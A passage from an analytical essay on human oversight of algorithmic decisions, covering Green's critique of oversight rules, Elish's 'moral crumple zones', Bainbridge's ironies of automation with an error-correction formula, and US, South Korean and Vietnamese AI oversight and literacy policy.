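Green's main objection is that officials often use their discretion badly. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges frequently overrode risk scores to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

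Green argues that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew about doubts over its accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consider its scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

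Green claims that requiring a human check reduces political demand for testing or banning the system. In *Loomis*, a court accepted a doubtful tool on condition that judges remained in charge, but the case doesn't show whether the court would otherwise have banned the tool or allowed it with no condition. Similarly, the 41 documents record what policymakers chose, but not what they would have chosen if human oversight had not been an option.

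Green recommends restricting agencies' use of algorithms, not leaving decisions to machines. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the case won approval. Such a law would make human oversight more valuable by preventing agencies from relying on it where it fails.

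### The nearest person takes the blame

Oversight rules can also shift blame from the organisations that choose a system to the people who operate it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares these operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, however, the operators protect the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control room's instruments led the operators to think there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but this account favoured people with more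 control by leaving out the designers of the misleading control room and the managers who had left a recurring blockage unrepaired.

Green describes a similar reaction after police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies that produced the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better detective work could have prevented this arrest, but the detectives had not chosen the system.

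The crash in Tempe only partly fits Elish's idea. The Uber operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company. She had no control over the software or Uber's decision to remove the second operator, but she could have watched the road and braked. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for that, as long as this didn't excuse Uber from fixing its own failures. Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the wrong people, but they don't show how often this happens.

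### What an overseer needs

Human oversight can work better than it did in most of Green's examples. In one encouraging case Green mentions, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and they overrode many of its errors. Supervisors had full discretion, and the county trained its staff. This doesn't prove that authority and training caused the good result, but the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial also had the expertise to judge each scan and the authority to decide. Green also suggests having people form their own view first, as Ghanem advised, a step that has improved results in some experiments.

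A more basic doubt comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as one of the "ironies of automation". Organisations often adopt a machine because it performs better than people, then ask those people to check it. However, an overseer doesn't have to be more accurate than the machine. They only have to correct more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones. If *e* is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that they wrongly override, then oversight reduces errors when

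*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. An overseer who corrects 40% of them but wrongly overrides 1% of the other 950 outputs fixes 20 errors and adds about 10, so the total falls to about 40. If a better version of the machine makes only 10 errors, the same overseer fixes 4 and still adds about 10, so the total rises to about 16. An organisation should therefore measure the effect of its oversight again whenever the system changes. Oversight can still be worthwhile when the total rises, if missing an error is much worse than wrongly overriding a correct output.

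An overseer's authority, time and training affect this calculation differently. Without the authority to override the machine, *c* is zero however skilled the overseer is. More time should raise *c*. Training helps if it raises *c* without raising *f* too much. The short text about ChatGPT failed to do this in the trial with high-school students. Regulators could require organisations to measure *c* and *f* by including cases with known answers in the overseers' work. If regulators interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as Laux and Ruschemeier suggest, they may already have a legal basis to require this.

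### Education and state laws in the United States

The United States seems a clearer case of training displacing regulation. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote AI education in schools, including a student competition and more teacher training. The next month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, called for both more AI training for workers and steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

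The two policies coincided, but there is little sign that one caused the other. Trump had already revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, three months before the education order. The December order justified limits on state laws mainly by the cost to companies of following 50 different sets of rules, not by the claim that educated citizens need less protection. The education order also didn't make the Senate willing to give up state laws, since senators voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ten-year ban from the budget bill.

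In May 2025, less than four weeks after the education order, Trump also signed the Take It Down Act. The law makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Melania Trump campaigned for the law and also promoted the education programme. As in the EU, politicians who wanted fewer general rules on AI still accepted a strict one against a harm with identifiable victims.

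California passed a law in 2024 to bring AI literacy into the school curriculum and a safety law for frontier developers in 2025. This shows that a government that invests in AI literacy can still regulate AI companies, though California might have regulated them sooner or more strictly without the education law. A comparison of all 50 states could be more informative, particularly if it tracked whether AI safety bills became less likely to pass after a state adopted a literacy programme. It would have to account for the possibility that states with more interest in AI are more likely to do both.

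### Oversight laws in Asia

South Korea and Vietnam require human oversight as part of broader AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires firms to provide human supervision for "high-impact" systems, along with risk management and explanations of how the systems reach their results. It also commits the government to developing AI specialists. Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and requires suppliers to let people supervise high-risk systems and intervene. At the start of 2026, Malaysia had voluntary guidelines and its government was preparing a bill.

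The World Economic Forum article described earlier argued that legal risk is leading firms in South Korea and Vietnam to spend more on oversight. So far that risk has been small. South Korea's largest fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a firm that neglects human supervision faces it only after ignoring an official order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Vietnam gave systems already in use at least a year to comply. If firms in these countries did spend more on oversight in 2026, they were probably preparing for later enforcement or responding to something other than fines.

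These laws combine human oversight with other duties, but that alone doesn't show that lawmakers saw them as complements. A legislature might require human oversight to strengthen its other rules, or because companies accept it more easily than a strict limit on errors. Drafts of the laws could help distinguish these motives. If lawmakers dropped a requirement to test a system's accuracy when they added a clause on human oversight, and gave that clause as the reason, this would be good evidence that oversight had replaced testing.
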